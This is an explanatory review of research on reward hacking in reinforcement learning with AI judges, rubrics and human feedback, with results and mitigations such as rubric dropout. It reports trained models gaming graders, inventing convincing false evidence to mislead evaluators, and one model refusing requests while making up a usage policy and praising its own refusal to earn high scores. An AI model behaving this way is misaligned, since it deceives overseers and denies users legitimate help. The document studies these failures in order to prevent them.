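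The reward model scores that Kwa and colleagues sampled looked light-tailed. So did the results when they searched for strings of text that would get the highest possible score from Starling-7B, a reward model from 2023. A model that output the best string 1% of the time would raise its average score by less than 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of 13.35. A more powerful search might find better strings. But Gao and colleagues still saw quality decline, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happened because the outputs with the largest errors also tend to be bad.

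An AI judge with a fixed maximum score can't have heavy-tailed errors. Models trained on its scores still over-optimize, so heavy-tailed errors can't be the only cause of over-optimization.

### Outputs the grader has never seen

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes an AI judge's score as the sum of three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

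When a judge is biased towards a feature of the output, such as length or self-praise, the score rises every time that feature appears, so training keeps making the feature more common. Noise that changes each time the judge grades an output averages out over many training steps, although in best-of-n selection a single lucky score can decide the winner.

A test on the starting model's outputs can easily miss such a bias. Suppose one output in 10,000 contains a phrase that raises its score by 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that outputs with and without the phrase otherwise score the same. The phrase adds only 0.0001 to the mean absolute error. But at $\beta=0.1$ the bias multiplies the odds of the phrase appearing by $e^{10}$, so the ideal trained model uses it in 69% of outputs. This is the extreme case, because a score capped at 1 can rise by 1 only from 0, but smaller biases grow in the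 same way when the penalty is weaker.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked this kind of change during training. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, scored the outputs of Qwen3-8B against medical rubrics. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to prompts from a separate test. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell to about 28%. GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%, and the gap between the two judges widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a second experiment, on science questions, Claude's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

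Yang and colleagues point out that a constant difference in severity between the judges can't produce this result, because it would shift one curve up or down without making the curves move in opposite directions. They acknowledge that Claude's own errors could also change as the answers change, but other evidence, such as increasingly uniform answers, suggests that the model was learning shortcuts.

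Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single shortcut always raises the score. With half the criteria ignored, Claude's average score late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical test and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science test. Scores still fell from their peak, but by less. On science questions, the drop was 16.4 points instead of 21.5.

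A more accurate judge helped more in a similar experiment. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same model with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with a panel of three leading models on 82.9% of medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted how many of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met since the last check were rejected by the whole panel.

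| Judge used in training | Medical: newly credited criteria the panel rejected | Science: newly credited criteria the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise with GPT-4o-mini doesn't by itself prove that the trained model was getting better at fooling the judge, because once real improvement stops, most new credits will be mistakes even if the judge makes them as often as before. Better evidence is that the score GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising after the panel's had leveled off. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving.

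The kinds of mistake hardly changed during training. Both judges gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, did not state the required point, or covered roughly the right topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the other judge. The kinds of error that training exploited were therefore already visible at the start, and a developer could have found them by reading the cases where the judge wrongly gave credit.

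*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* uses an exact checker to measure the true score, which avoids doubts about the reference. When a model was trained on an over-generous grader, that grader's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on a grader that rewarded only recall, the share of required items an answer includes, ended with a grader score of 0.974 and a true score of 0.692. The model had learned to cite 7.4 items per answer, up from 6.1. Training on an AI judge raised the true score to 0.865, and the model cited fewer items. The test had only 96 problems, but the results fit the arithmetic of overrated outputs, because generosity towards one kind of bad answer did more harm than the judge's less systematic mistakes.

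### When people approve more wrong answers

Human error rates can change too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses human judgments, or a substitute for them, as the reward. They trained small models on two tasks and asked people to check the outputs. In the first, 35 evaluators had the model's argument and three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. In the second, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

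| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs approved: before, after | Overall human error: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions, reward model for general chat | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The approval rates for wrong outputs cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the increase. The evaluators also spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as on those from before training. The models had learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to invent more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

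The size of this effect in ordinary training is in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they consider major bugs in that study's code. The question-answering model received only the short opening of each passage, so it often lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model received none of the passage. After they corrected these problems in one of the three setups, accuracy rose along with the reward. The original team defends the limits as realistic because human graders often lack the time to check a long source.

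Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. The original figures are therefore best read as evidence of what happens when neither the model nor its grader can check the facts. Training can then only make answers sound more convincing, and people short of time make more errors when judging them.

### When the reference judge is wrong too

Most of these studies use a stronger AI model as the reference, and training can exploit that model's errors too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated GPT-OSS-120B's scores, from 0 to 9, as true quality and trained smaller judges to imitate them. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. After this training, both kinds agreed with GPT-OSS-120B about equally well on a fixed test.

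The two kinds of judge gave very different results as training rewards. Models trained with judges that scored immediately followed the familiar pattern, in which the judge's score rose while the score from GPT-OSS-120B, the study's measure of quality, eventually fell. With reasoning judges, GPT-OSS-120B's score rose to very high levels, so by that measure they had solved the problem.

When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that a model trained from Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add an assessment praising its own refusal. This also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public test judged by GPT-4.1, the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This happened even though the researchers had added instructions to the judges'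 prompt to guard against such tricks.

A rubric can also lead accurate judges to the wrong conclusion. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel of three models to compare the medical model's answers from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

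The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% penalized errors or unwanted content. Longer answers meet more criteria of the first kind. This is only a correlation, and no experiment tested it by changing the balance of criteria. But it shows that the error can lie in the rubric itself, where a more accurate judge can't correct it.

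### Choosing and updating a grader for training

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested which measurements made before training predict its result. They built ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, then used each in turn as the measure of true quality for the other nine. A reward model's overall accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-n selection and 0.61 with the outcome of training. Reward models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

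Accuracy on pairs of middling and poor outputs best predicted the outcome of best-of-n, while accuracy on pairs of excellent and middling outputs best predicted the outcome of training. Wen, Lou and colleagues say this is because training pushes the outputs further up the range. The difference also fits the formula in *Chasing the Tail*, by which scoring a few average outputs above the excellent ones does more harm than reversing the order of the excellent ones. However, randomly flipped labels may not resemble the errors of real reward models, because those models often favor particular features.

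No test made beforehand can cover outputs that appear only during training, so another approach is to update the grader as the model changes, as Bai and colleagues did with their weekly human comparisons. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method that gives the reward model access to the trained model's internal activations and adjusts a small part of the reward model at every step. This raised win rates by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points on a chat test and by 6.3 points on summaries. But the updates use the reward model's own highest- and lowest-scored outputs as examples of good and bad work, so they will treat a bad output as good if it has already reached the top of the score range.

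Developers can also watch for the point at which training stops helping. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the probability the model assigned to its rubric-guided answers with and without access to the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires. In all four of their main training runs, a measure based on this difference peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, and calculating it required no grading by the panel. The training judge's score was still at or near its highest when training ended, so it couldn't be used to detect this point.
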